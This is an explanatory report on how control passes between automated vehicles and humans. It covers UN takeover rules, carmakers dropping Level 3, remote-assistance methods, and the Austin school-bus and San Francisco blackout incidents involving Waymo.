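*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) follows much the same logic. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The first version took effect in January 2021 and limited these systems to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows lane changes and speeds up to 130 km/h.

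The regulation calls the request a *transition demand*. For an event known in advance, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody takes over. At 130 km/h, that could require the 524 metres shown in the table, although the car may slow down while it waits. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or a load falling from a truck, the car must send the demand "upon detection". No rule could require an earlier demand, but this requirement doesn't cover errors the car fails to detect.

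After the demand, the car keeps driving. It has to make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, it begins a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. After a severe failure, it may begin immediately. The car switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s². It should stop in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder if it can change lanes by itself, or otherwise its own lane.

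Under a separate rule for sudden danger, the car must carry out an emergency manoeuvre by itself if braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent a collision, using its full braking power if necessary. At 130 km/h this applies to any stationary obstacle within about 130 metres. The car may delay handing over control until the danger has passed, which helps prevent a startled driver from interrupting a correct response.

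The car also has to check that someone is available to take over. It sends a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, in the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it warns the driver and sends the demand at most 15 seconds later.

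These limits are fairly generous. A driver who fell asleep just after passing the check could go 45 seconds before the demand and 55 before the car began to stop. At 130 km/h, the car would travel almost two kilometres in those 55 seconds. The automation is still driving throughout, so the delay is harmless unless the car encounters something it can't handle.

A driver can end the automation by taking hold of the wheel after a takeover demand, but only if the car confirms that they are attentive. Looking at the road or the mirrors counts as being attentive, so this check covers steps 2 and 3 of a takeover but can't establish step 4.

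UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in general. The new Regulation 185 covers cars, buses and trucks, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Countries have six months from official notification to object, and the rules fail only if more than a fifth of them do, according to the United Nations (2026) notice. The rules therefore can't take effect before late December 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a companion change under which Regulation 157 would no longer apply to lane-keeping systems approved under the new rules.

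### Making the return easier

Carmakers can do little about a truck that appears at 140 metres, but they can help drivers respond when there is more time. The cheapest improvement is a good warning. A driver looking at a phone may miss a purely visual request to take over. Sound and vibration both work much better, and a staged warning can add them in turn, with a brief jolt of the brakes if the driver still doesn't respond. However, if the first stage is only a message on the display, the driver may lose several seconds before the louder stage begins.

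Regulation 157 also requires the car's own displays to stop showing films or other entertainment as soon as the demand begins, which removes a distraction and alerts the driver. This has no effect on handheld phones, which slow drivers' takeovers more. Zhang and colleagues would ban drivers from using handheld devices wherever a takeover could be urgent. They also think training drivers to take over could achieve more than inventing new kinds of alarm.

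Another option is to tell the driver what the problem is. A message such as "Truck blocking lane" should help with step 4 in a way that a beep can't. The closest evidence in the meta-analysis is that requests indicating where the hazard is, for example by sounding from one side, had almost no effect on takeover time. Such requests could still improve the driver's choice of action, because takeover time measures only how quickly the driver first acts.

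The car can describe a hazard accurately only if it has classified it correctly. When it sends a takeover request because it cannot interpret its sensor data, an accurate message would be something like "unclear obstacle ahead". A confident but wrong explanation could be worse than none, since the driver might look for roadworks and miss the man on the median.

*Shared control* helps with the last step, steadying the car. Instead of switching off at once, the system goes on steering together with the driver for a few seconds and gradually withdraws. In a simple version, the steering angle is a weighted average:

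steering angle = *a* × driver's angle + (1 − *a*) × system's angle

The weight *a* rises from 0 to 1 during the handover, which smooths out the clumsy first movements of a driver who was reading a moment ago. This blending works badly if the system is wrong about the road. Suppose the driver turns the wheel 10 degrees to avoid a truck that the system hasn't detected, so the system's own steering angle is zero. Halfway through the handover, the car steers only 5 degrees, and the driver has to turn the wheel further to make up for the system's mistake.

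Under Regulation 157, a driver who steers firmly enough overrides the system. Once the system is off, a corrective steering function may fade out gradually to help the driver get used to steering again. The car must not switch automatically to ordinary lane keeping, presumably so that drivers don't let go of the wheel thinking Level 3 is still on. Emergency braking and stability control stay available throughout, which seems sensible because they step in only when a crash is close and otherwise don't interfere with the driver's choices.

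### Carmakers step back

The two companies that first sold Level 3 in Europe have both dropped it from their revised flagships. BMW doesn't offer its system on the updated 7 Series, citing weak demand, but is still developing the technology (Padeanu, 2026, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*). Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class. EVMagz, citing the German newspaper Handelsblatt, attributes this to high costs, technical complexity and limited demand.

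Drive Pilot was the only certified Level 3 system in the United States, according to InsideEVs, so its withdrawal left American buyers without one. Stellantis announced in February 2025 that its own system was ready, but has since shelved the project without bringing it to market. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 attributed the decision to cost, technical difficulty and doubts about demand in *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026).

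China, where Changan has its pilot fleet, is cautiously moving the other way. S&P Global expects Level 3 to remain a slow-growing niche worldwide until 2030.

The conditions that make a takeover manageable also make the product less useful. In America, Drive Pilot worked only on selected highways in California and parts of Nevada, in good weather and behind another vehicle, and WardsAuto gives its top speed there as 40 mph (64 km/h). At that speed the car travels about 180 metres in ten seconds, a distance far easier to provide than 361 metres. But few people will pay a lot for a car that drives itself only in slow traffic and good weather. In Germany the limit was 95 km/h, and heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* reports that with this limit, many other restrictions and the need for drivers to be ready within a few seconds, the system didn't attract enough customers.

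The manufacturer is partly liable while a Level 3 system is driving, so it has to spend more on testing and backup hardware and accept more legal risk. BMW's newer supervised system offers hands-off motorway driving at up to 130 km/h for a fraction of what the company's Level 3 system cost, according to S&P Global.

Mercedes describes its supervised replacement as a route back to Level 3 and eventually Level 4, but hasn't given a date. Until then, its customers get a system that works in many more places but requires the constant human attention that Level 3 was supposed to make unnecessary.

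## How a remote person advises a driverless vehicle

When the software in a driverless taxi or truck can't resolve a situation, it sends a request to an operations centre. A person there either gives advice (remote assistance) or, much more rarely, steers and brakes the vehicle from a distance (remote driving). This person usually has more time to respond than a Level 3 driver, because the vehicle is supposed to stop or keep driving safely until an answer arrives.

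### One request from start to finish

Suppose a robotaxi has detected an overturned truck across its lane and stopped behind it. The oncoming lane is empty, but the software isn't allowed to cross the solid line between the lanes. The robotaxi sends a request to a remote person, along with live images from its cameras.

The request has to reach a suitable person. Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, describe a centre where software assesses each request by urgency and type of vehicle, queues it and matches it with the next free, qualified operator. Waymo certifies its agents for particular kinds of request and gives them only the tools for those requests. Tesla told Senator Markey in a letter that its staff can't connect to a car at will, because internal software assigns each connection.

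The agent usually doesn't know how the car got into its current situation. Tener and Lanir's screen therefore shows signs from earlier stretches of road, warnings about what lies ahead, and whether the car or the human is in control. Zoox shows its staff what the car's sensors pick up, including sound, and the car's planned actions. Motional's staff can see the car's surroundings but have no access to cabin cameras or sound. From such images, the agent has to judge, for example, whether a white shape is a truck on its side, whether anyone is standing behind it, and whether the oncoming lane is clear.

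Some requests, such as checking whether the cabin is clean, need only a quick answer. The agent might suggest a path around the truck or approve one the software has proposed.

Before the car moves, its software checks the agent's answer against its own current view of the road. In an example from Waymo's letter, an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because it had detected a cyclist who would soon be in the way. When the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the agent proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so. May Mobility's system also blocks expired commands, which is useful if the scene changes while the agent is thinking.

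This check catches a bad answer only if the car has detected the problem. If the agent suggests a path over a fallen cable that neither the agent nor the car has detected, the car will probably follow that path.

Once the car is past the truck, the agent disconnects and waits for the next request. Ending a remote driving session takes more care. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) points out that the vehicle must tell the operator when it can drive itself again, and has the operator monitor the vehicle until they disconnect. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, as with a flat tyre, the centre can send a field team.

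### Which part of the driving the human takes over

*Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) sorts the options by the part of the driving software that the human replaces or assists. It counts the first three in the table as remote driving and the last three as remote assistance.

| Option | What the human supplies | What the vehicle does |
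|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Steering, acceleration and braking | Carries out the commands |
| Shared control | Steering, acceleration and braking | Overrides commands that would cause a collision |
| Trajectory guidance | An exact path and speed | Follows them |
| Waypoint guidance | A series of points to pass through | Plans the exact path and speed, avoiding obstacles |
| Path choice | A choice among proposed paths | Proposes the paths, refines the chosen one and drives it |
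| Perception modification | A correction to the vehicle's model of the scene | Plans and drives |

Direct control can rescue a vehicle whose perception has failed completely, since the operator drives from the video. But the operator can't feel the vehicle move and depends on a steady connection. Shared control also protects against the operator's mistakes, but only if the vehicle's perception works. With waypoints, the vehicle does more of the driving, but it may keep stopping while the operator chooses the next waypoint.

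The boundary between assistance and driving isn't sharp. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) classifies trajectory guidance as assistance because, in its version, the operator draws a path with a mouse and the vehicle controls its own speed and avoids collisions.

Path choice, also called collaborative planning, would suit the truck blocking the lane. Majstorović and Diermeyer (2023), in *Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles*, designed a version for vehicles that can't continue without leaving their operational design domain. The software temporarily widens the area in which it may plan, adding places such as bus lanes, parking areas and pavements, or the far side of a solid line. It then looks for routes through this larger area and scores each segment of road:

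cost = *w*₁ × distance + *w*₂ / preference

The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ balance a short route against an acceptable one, and developers give higher preference values to places where they would rather the car drive. Suppose *w*₁ is 1 and *w*₂ is 100. A 40-metre detour through a bus lane with a preference of 5 scores 40 + 20 = 60. A 30-metre detour over a pavement with a preference of 2 scores 30 + 50 = 80. The software recommends the bus lane because its score is lower, even though the detour is longer.

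The operator usually sees no more than three paths, because a longer list could overwhelm them. Each path comes with a description of the limits it would exceed. After the operator picks one, the software checks whether the choice is valid. If it isn't, the process starts again. The operator is responsible for the legality of the exception, while the vehicle remains responsible for safety and can stop at any time.

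A practical difficulty with such systems is that they need deep access to the driving software. In a simulation described in *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs*, Le Large, Brecht and colleagues (2025) let operators relax the planner's limits without changing the vehicle's original software components.

None of this helps if the car hasn't detected the truck, because the proposed paths might then run straight through it.

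### Correcting the vehicle's model of the scene

Feiler and Diermeyer questioned whether suggesting a path to a stuck vehicle makes sense in *The Perception Modification Concept to Free the Path of An Automated Vehicle* (2021). A planner normally searches all the free space, so if it hasn't found a drivable path that exists, the map of free space is probably wrong. A vehicle whose map shows an object in the way won't drive through it, even if the operator draws a path there. They proposed letting the operator correct the map instead.

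The argument is convincing for phantom objects but weaker for the solid line, where the vehicle interprets the scene correctly and a rule stops it from proceeding.

Phantoms are hard to eliminate without missing more real objects. Cars also stop for real things that a human would drive over or through, such as small branches, packaging or steam from a manhole. Mistakes in detecting objects were the largest category in one analysis of California's disengagement reports, with 708 of 2,629 cases in 2021 (cited in Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*).

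Feiler and Diermeyer's vehicle represents its surroundings in two ways. One is a list of objects with their positions, sizes and speeds. The other is an *occupancy grid*, a map divided into small cells that are either occupied or free. The researchers put a new piece of software between these data and the planner. If a car has stopped for a cloud of steam, it works like this:

1. The car sends its video, object list, grid and planned path to the operator, whose screen combines them in a three-dimensional view.
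2. The operator sees that the supposed object is only steam.
3. The operator clicks points on the ground around it to form a polygon, which marks the area as drivable.
4. The software finds the detections inside the polygon and tags them as "ignored".
5. The planner calculates a new path and the screen displays it, but the car doesn't move yet.
6. The operator confirms, and the car drives along the path.

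The correction has to cover both the object list and the grid, because an obstacle left in either one would still block the car. Step 5 lets the operator see the consequences of a correction before it takes effect.

The researchers tested the method in a simulator with phantoms in the list, in the grid and in both, and with a phantom one metre in front of a real object. In these cases the operator could correct the scene and get the car moving again. They also included a real obstacle that the car had detected correctly and that the operator should leave alone. The simulated car's planner could only drive straight ahead and slow down for obstacles. The tests show that the mechanism works, but not how often operators would use it correctly.

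Perception modification also makes the vehicle less able to catch the operator's mistakes. When an operator suggests a path, the car can reject it because it has detected something there. With perception modification, the operator tells the car to ignore what it detected, so if the operator mistakes a real object for steam, the car will no longer reject a path through it.

Feiler and Diermeyer therefore make the operator responsible for the marked area, while the car handles everything outside it. The operator has to keep watching and withdraw the marking if, for example, a pedestrian walks into the area. The researchers recommend limiting the car's speed so that the operator has time to do this. At 10 km/h, a car travels 5.6 metres in the two seconds that an operator might need to notice the pedestrian and react.

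The method also needs a vehicle that keeps perception and planning separate. *End-to-end* systems, which use one network to turn sensor data into driving decisions, generally have no object list for an operator to edit. In 2024, Brecht and colleagues knew of no remote-help method designed for such systems.

### Adding an object the vehicle missed

The original version of perception modification can remove a phantom obstacle, but it can't add a truck that the software missed, because its polygon can only mark an area as drivable. Adding one seems technically straightforward. The operator would outline the truck, the software would enter it as an obstacle in the list and the grid, and the planner would avoid it like any other obstacle.

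Later work partly addresses this. In Majstorović and colleagues' description, the vehicle classifies the outlined area as either free space or an obstacle. Brecht and colleagues suggest also letting operators edit the map, the properties of objects and predictions of how objects will move. Kerbl and Diermeyer have since extended the method, with a proof of concept, in *How to Assist the Perception of Automated Vehicles Remotely* (2026).

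A stationary object is easier to add than a moving one, for which the operator would also have to supply a speed and direction that could be wrong a second later. But wrongly adding an object usually does less harm than wrongly deleting one, so a vehicle could reasonably accept additions with fewer checks.

The bigger problem is getting an operator to look at the scene in time, because a car that fails to detect a truck sends no request for help. Marking objects the car has missed can help mainly when it has stopped for some other reason. For instance, it might stop for the truck's driver standing in the road, and the operator might then see that the car hasn't detected the truck behind him. Outlining the truck would keep the car from driving into it.

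The outline could in principle protect other cars too. Feiler and Diermeyer mention an existing European standard for sharing perception data between vehicles. A car that received the truck's outline before arriving wouldn't have to recognise the truck itself, so one operator's correction could prevent an undetected error in every car that followed.

### How experts rank the options

Brecht and colleagues compared the six options in a workshop with eight experts from research and industry. The experts watched simulated videos of five situations in which a car gets stuck. They then rated each option from very low to very high on five criteria:

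- **Completion time** runs from the moment the request appears on the operator's screen until the car needs no further monitoring.
- **Risk from human error** is the danger that a wrong or inaccurate input would create.
- **Network robustness** is how well the option copes with delays, lost data and dropped connections.
- **Mental demand** is the effort that the operator needs to perceive and solve the problem.
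- **Controllability** is how well the operator can judge the danger and carry out a suitable response.

The table gives the rankings averaged over all five situations, with 1 as the best.

| Option | Completion time | Risk from human error | Network robustness | Mental demand | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Shared control | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
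| Trajectory guidance | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Waypoint guidance | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Path choice | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Perception modification | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

With perception modification, the operator can correct how the car interprets the scene in a few quick clicks, but then has little opportunity to adjust what the car does with the correction. Direct control lets the operator adjust constantly with a steering wheel, but it takes more effort and depends more on the network.

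The best option varied a lot with the situation. Perception modification ranked first for a phantom object in a one-way street and for a badly parked car at a junction, and tied for first with path choice for a double-parked car behind a solid line. It ranked last for unmapped roadworks and for a left turn across busy traffic. Half the experts thought perception modification couldn't solve the left turn, because the car's difficulty was finding a gap and it wasn't clear what the operator should correct.

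Shared control ranked first in both of those situations but last for the phantom object, probably because its collision avoidance would also react to the phantom. The experts still ranked it first overall because it can be used in many situations, and path choice and perception modification tied for second. Brecht and colleagues recommend that a remote-help system include all three.

The experts judged descriptions of the six methods and did not operate a vehicle with any of them during the workshop. The research team also has a stake in the result, because it belongs to the institute at the Technical University of Munich that developed perception modification, and Diermeyer co-wrote both papers. No situation involved an object that the car had missed, so the rankings don't measure how well any option would handle one.

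### Tests with operators

Three newer studies had people try some of these methods. In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml showed 18 people videos of six real traffic situations, such as narrow streets and roadworks. The participants solved each situation in three ways: labelling an obstacle as "free", "static object" or "dynamic object" (perception modification), drawing a path with a pen, and tapping waypoints on the road.

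| Method | Average time per request | Workload (1 = low, 21 = high) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling the obstacle | 28 s | 5.0 |
| Drawing a path | 34 s | 6.9 |
| Tapping waypoints | 36 s | 6.2 |

The differences in time could be due to chance, but the lower workload of labelling was statistically significant. Pressing one of three buttons takes only a moment, so most of the 28 seconds probably went into understanding the scene, which a better input method can't shorten much. Participants got faster during the session, partly because they saw the same six situations three times, so a real operator facing a new scene might well be slower.

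The study measured time, workload and preferences, but not whether the answers were right. The screen also marked the obstacle with a blue rectangle, so participants never had to find something the car had missed.

Colley and colleagues gave 23 people a harder task. Simulated cars approached motorway roadworks at about 120 km/h, and each participant had two minutes to guide one to four of them through. Participants could see only 200 metres ahead of each car at the normal zoom level, so guiding it took at least ten inputs when drawing a path, seven with waypoints and three when choosing among proposed paths.

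Participants preferred choosing a path and rated it the most usable method, although they were less satisfied with it. They resolved the fewest requests when drawing paths. They could handle several cars at once, but they performed worse. The simulation had no network delay, so a real system would be at least somewhat harder to use.

The two studies had different results for drawing paths, which Nick and colleagues' participants found more usable than waypoints. The difference may come from the tasks, since drawing one line round one obstacle is intuitive, but doing it ten times for each of four cars is a lot of work.

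Tener and Lanir tried a simpler kind of input, a tablet interface with commands such as "bypass from left" or "wait", which leaves the vehicle to work out the manoeuvre. They built a prototype with 175 screens and evaluated it with 14 experienced remote operators, using three situations: police blocking the road, a merge into heavy traffic and a stationary obstacle. The menu changes with the problem, and the researchers assume that the vehicle will usually recognise why it is stuck. If the vehicle gets the reason wrong, the menu may not contain the right command.

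Good displays matter as much as good controls. The participants in Nick and colleagues' study all gave the front camera view the maximum relevance score of 7, compared with 5 for the mirrors and under 2 for the map. But Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026) point out in *A matter of perspective* that the usual first-person view can hide objects and distort the scene.

A display can also outline the objects that the vehicle has detected. An operator could then easily tell if it had missed a truck, because that truck would be the only vehicle without an outline. However, *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles to Support Remote Assistant's Understanding* (2025) warns that badly chosen explanations can make people trust a system too much. An operator might check only the outlined objects and overlook the rest.

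Operators who monitor several vehicles can intervene when they don't need to. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* tested a display that estimated how likely each vehicle was to need help and showed a timer and an alert when a vehicle was stationary. The alert reduced unnecessary interventions.

### What seven companies let their staff do

Companies have mostly chosen methods that leave the driving to the vehicle. The seven that replied to Senator Markey described their staff's powers as follows.

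| Company | What remote staff may do | Direct control of the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | None |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the vehicle's own | None |
| Motional | Approve a plan, suggest another path or direct the car to stop | None |
| Nuro | Give limited input in unusual or ambiguous situations | None |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path or nudge it a short distance | As a last resort, up to 10 mph (16 km/h) |
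| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | None, apart from an unused tool for moving a stopped car at 2 mph |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | None |

Tesla is the clear exception because its staff may take direct control, but only after every other option has failed and while the car is moving at no more than 2 mph (3 km/h). The system checks the connection quality and the car's condition before accepting commands. Tesla allows this so that staff can move a badly placed car immediately instead of waiting for somebody to reach it. The speed limit is consistent with research that Colley and colleagues cite, according to which remote takeovers are safe only below about 10 mph or after the vehicle has pulled over.

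Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool that comes close. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent could prompt it to creep forward at fixed steering angles until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme, including whether its activities counted as remote assistance rather than remote driving, and confirmed that the programme followed industry guidelines.

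The other companies base their safety case on the vehicle's ability to reject advice. Interiano, for example, writes that Aurora's trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. The engineer Philip Koopman (2026) disputes that remote staff therefore have no safety role. He argues that anyone whose input affects what the vehicle does is involved in its safety, and that vehicles don't always reject bad advice.

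Remote staff also can't be expected to notice a hazard the car has missed. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that remote staff don't continuously monitor any vehicle or group of vehicles, and the company's letter adds that they aren't responsible for identifying when a car needs intervention. Zoox describes its team as monitoring the fleet, but its staff, too, get involved only when a car sends a request.

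## When remote help gives the wrong answer or comes too late

Two events less than a month apart tested the companies' claim that their vehicles stay safe when remote staff give bad advice or none. In San Francisco in December 2025, remote staff answered too slowly, and cars stood in the road waiting. In Austin in January 2026, a remote agent gave a wrong answer, and the car acted on it.

### A wrong answer in Austin

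At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms (stop signs that swing out from the side) extended. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) sets out what happened next:

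1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for the bus. It was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a prompt: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, in the lane next to the Waymo car.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it did the same.

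There was no crash. The NTSB has published only preliminary facts and hasn't determined a probable cause, so why the agent gave that answer is still unknown. The prompt combined two questions (is it a school bus, and are its signals on?), which probably made it harder to answer correctly. The agent may also have had a poor view of the bus, or taken the passing cars as a sign that nobody needed to stop.

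In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report based on the companies' replies to Senator Edward J. Markey, his office asks whether the agent held a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. Neither a missing licence nor a slow connection seems a likely explanation. The agent worked at a US site, and Waymo's typical delay from those sites is 0.15 seconds. A delay that short would matter only if the signals had just changed, and the car had already stopped for the bus by then.

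Whatever the reason, the human made things worse. The car had stopped correctly, and the agent's answer turned a correct decision into an error.

### Why the car accepted the answer

Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that its driving software rejects unsafe path suggestions, but the Austin agent was answering a factual question. The car had sent the prompt because its software hadn't determined the answer, so it had little to check the agent's response against. The lane ahead may also have been clear. The danger was that a child might step into it, which is why the law makes drivers wait.

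How much should one answer count for? Suppose the software gives an 80 per cent probability that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 98 per cent of the time. (Both numbers are invented.) After a "No", Bayes' rule gives the probability that the signals are active anyway:

(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98) = 7.5 per cent

So the agent is probably right, but that isn't enough to justify driving on. Waiting another ten seconds does almost no harm, and a 1 in 13 chance of illegally passing a bus full of children is far too high. If a second agent also answered "No", and the two made their mistakes independently, that chance would fall to about 1 in 600. The mistakes of two people looking at the same blurred picture wouldn't be independent, so the real gain would be smaller. Still, a developer could require a second opinion for "No" and accept a single "Yes",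 since a mistaken "Yes" only wastes time. Waymo doesn't explain in its letter how its software weighs an agent's answer.

The Austin case refutes the broad claim that vehicles ignore dangerous advice, but not the narrower claim that they won't follow a suggested path into something they have detected.

We can't tell from one case how often agents get it wrong. All seven companies refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their staff help vehicles. Waymo provides more than 400,000 paid trips a week. If a quarter of those trips needed an answer from an agent and 1 answer in 1,000 were wrong, agents would make about 100 mistakes a week, most of them presumably harmless. The real number could easily be ten times higher or lower.

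The senator also asked about crashes and near misses in which remote help had played a part. Motional said it had none, while Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential. Waymo does say that it judges agents on correctness and handling time, and that an agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and must retrain. Measuring both makes sense, but pressure to answer quickly is undesirable when the question is about a school bus.

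### A software fault with the same result

Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses for months before the Austin agent's answer, and the first known cause was in the software. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes a case in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A driverless car stopped for a bus, then drove round its front and down its far side, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

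Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the fault to a software release that the company deployed broadly in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Because Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses, a car waiting for a school bus could then calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off. Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

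Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students were being picked up and dropped off. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked the company on the regulator's behalf whether it would comply. Waymo declined because it considered its software fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

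The recall report doesn't mention remote assistance. But in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent almost six weeks before the January case, NHTSA asked Waymo what part remote assistance plays in deciding whether a car may pass a stopped school bus. It also demanded video of any remote session connected with an incident.

In November 2026 the regulator opened a *recall query* covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query is an inquiry into whether a recall worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. The regulator will examine both the fix and the causes of the later incidents.

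Those causes may well differ. The recalled fault made a car move off because of its own calculation, whereas the car on East Oltorf Street moved off after a person's answer. Correcting the fault wouldn't prevent a car from moving off after such an answer. The fix may also have made cars wait more reliably and so left more decisions to agents, but nobody has published figures that would show this.

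Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That's encouraging but weaker evidence than it sounds, because schools close for the summer and a violation has to be seen or recorded to be cited. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, notes that most of the reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while those from Atlanta depended on witnesses.

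Koopman counts two failed fixes and asks how anyone can trust the next announcement that the problem is solved. He argues that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars during school hours or used bus-tracking apps to keep its cars away from the buses. By his back-of-the-envelope estimate, Waymo's record around school buses is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. Human drivers set a low standard, since five of the six vehicles that passed the Austin bus had no connection with Waymo. He expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, and its recommendations won't be binding.

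### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune described videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections, some with their hazard lights blinking, while other drivers swerved around them. One resident counted five Waymos at the intersection outside his apartment. Waymo paused its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

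The cars could cross a junction with dead traffic lights without help. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the software treats such a junction as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that the cars crossed more than 7,000 of these junctions that Saturday. But a car would occasionally send a request for confirmation first. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

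The trouble came from so many cars requesting help at once. Requests usually have unrelated causes, such as a double-parked van in Phoenix or roadworks in Los Angeles, so they are spread out over time and a shared pool of agents can handle them. In a power cut, the same software rule prompts hundreds of cars to request help within minutes. Each request may also take longer to answer, because the streets are jammed and police officers are directing traffic. A wildfire, flood or earthquake would cause the same kind of surge.

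### How many answers can 70 people give?

Take Waymo's February 2026 figures of about 70 agents on duty and more than 3,000 cars. If an answer takes 20 seconds (an assumption, since the company gives no exact figure), the most the agents can give is:

70 agents × 3,600 seconds / 20 seconds = 12,600 answers an hour

That's 4.2 answers an hour for each of 3,000 cars, or one every 14 minutes. Above that rate, the queue keeps growing. If 15,000 requests an hour came in, 2,400 would be waiting after the first hour, and a new request would wait more than 11 minutes. Because the pool is so large, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of only about three seconds even at 95 per cent of capacity, so managers who watch waiting times would get little warning before an overload.

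The San Francisco backlog must have formed far below this limit, though. If all 7,000 crossings had required an answer, 70 agents taking 20 seconds per answer could have handled them in 33 minutes. The backlog could have built up because agents were also serving other cities and may answer only the kinds of request they are certified for. Answers may also have taken much longer than 20 seconds, and a car stuck in a jam could have sent repeated requests.

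Suppose that only 20 agents could take these requests and that each answer took a minute. They could give 1,200 answers an hour, a tenth of the earlier figure. Now suppose that 300 cars each drive for five minutes before they reach a junction that triggers a request. At first they send 3,600 requests an hour, three times what the agents can handle. A stopped car doesn't reach the next junction, however, so the queue eventually levels off:

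300 cars / 20 answers a minute = 15 minutes per cycle, made up of 5 minutes driving and 10 minutes waiting

At any moment, about 200 of the 300 cars are standing still. The queue stops growing only because most of the fleet is already in it, and by then the waiting cars are blocking the streets. Software that answered most of the questions itself would reduce the load a lot, but only if the cars could act on its answers without waiting for confirmation.

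This gets harder as fleets grow. With its planned 20,000 vehicles, Waymo would need about 470 agents on duty to keep the same number per car. The company expects to need fewer because better software has materially reduced requests per mile. But a rare event that triggers a request in every car could still overwhelm a staff sized for ordinary days.

### What Waymo's critics wanted

Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble, and worried about thousands of robotaxis blocking roads after an earthquake. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, called for federal regulation of remote operations, including a requirement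 for backup staff for catastrophic failures. Both wanted companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size.

Smith considers three explanations in the Stanford commentary *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The power cut might have taken down the wireless network, the cars might have rejected all the agents' suggestions, or the company might have sorted and assigned requests poorly. Waymo's account of a backlog fits the last explanation best. Smith has seen poor queue management elsewhere in the industry and says it can cause spiralling delays worse than those caused by a staff shortage.

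He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If car A can't move until car B does, answering A's request first doesn't help, and a system that treats each car separately can't work out the right order. An agent with a view of the whole junction could better judge which car to help first.

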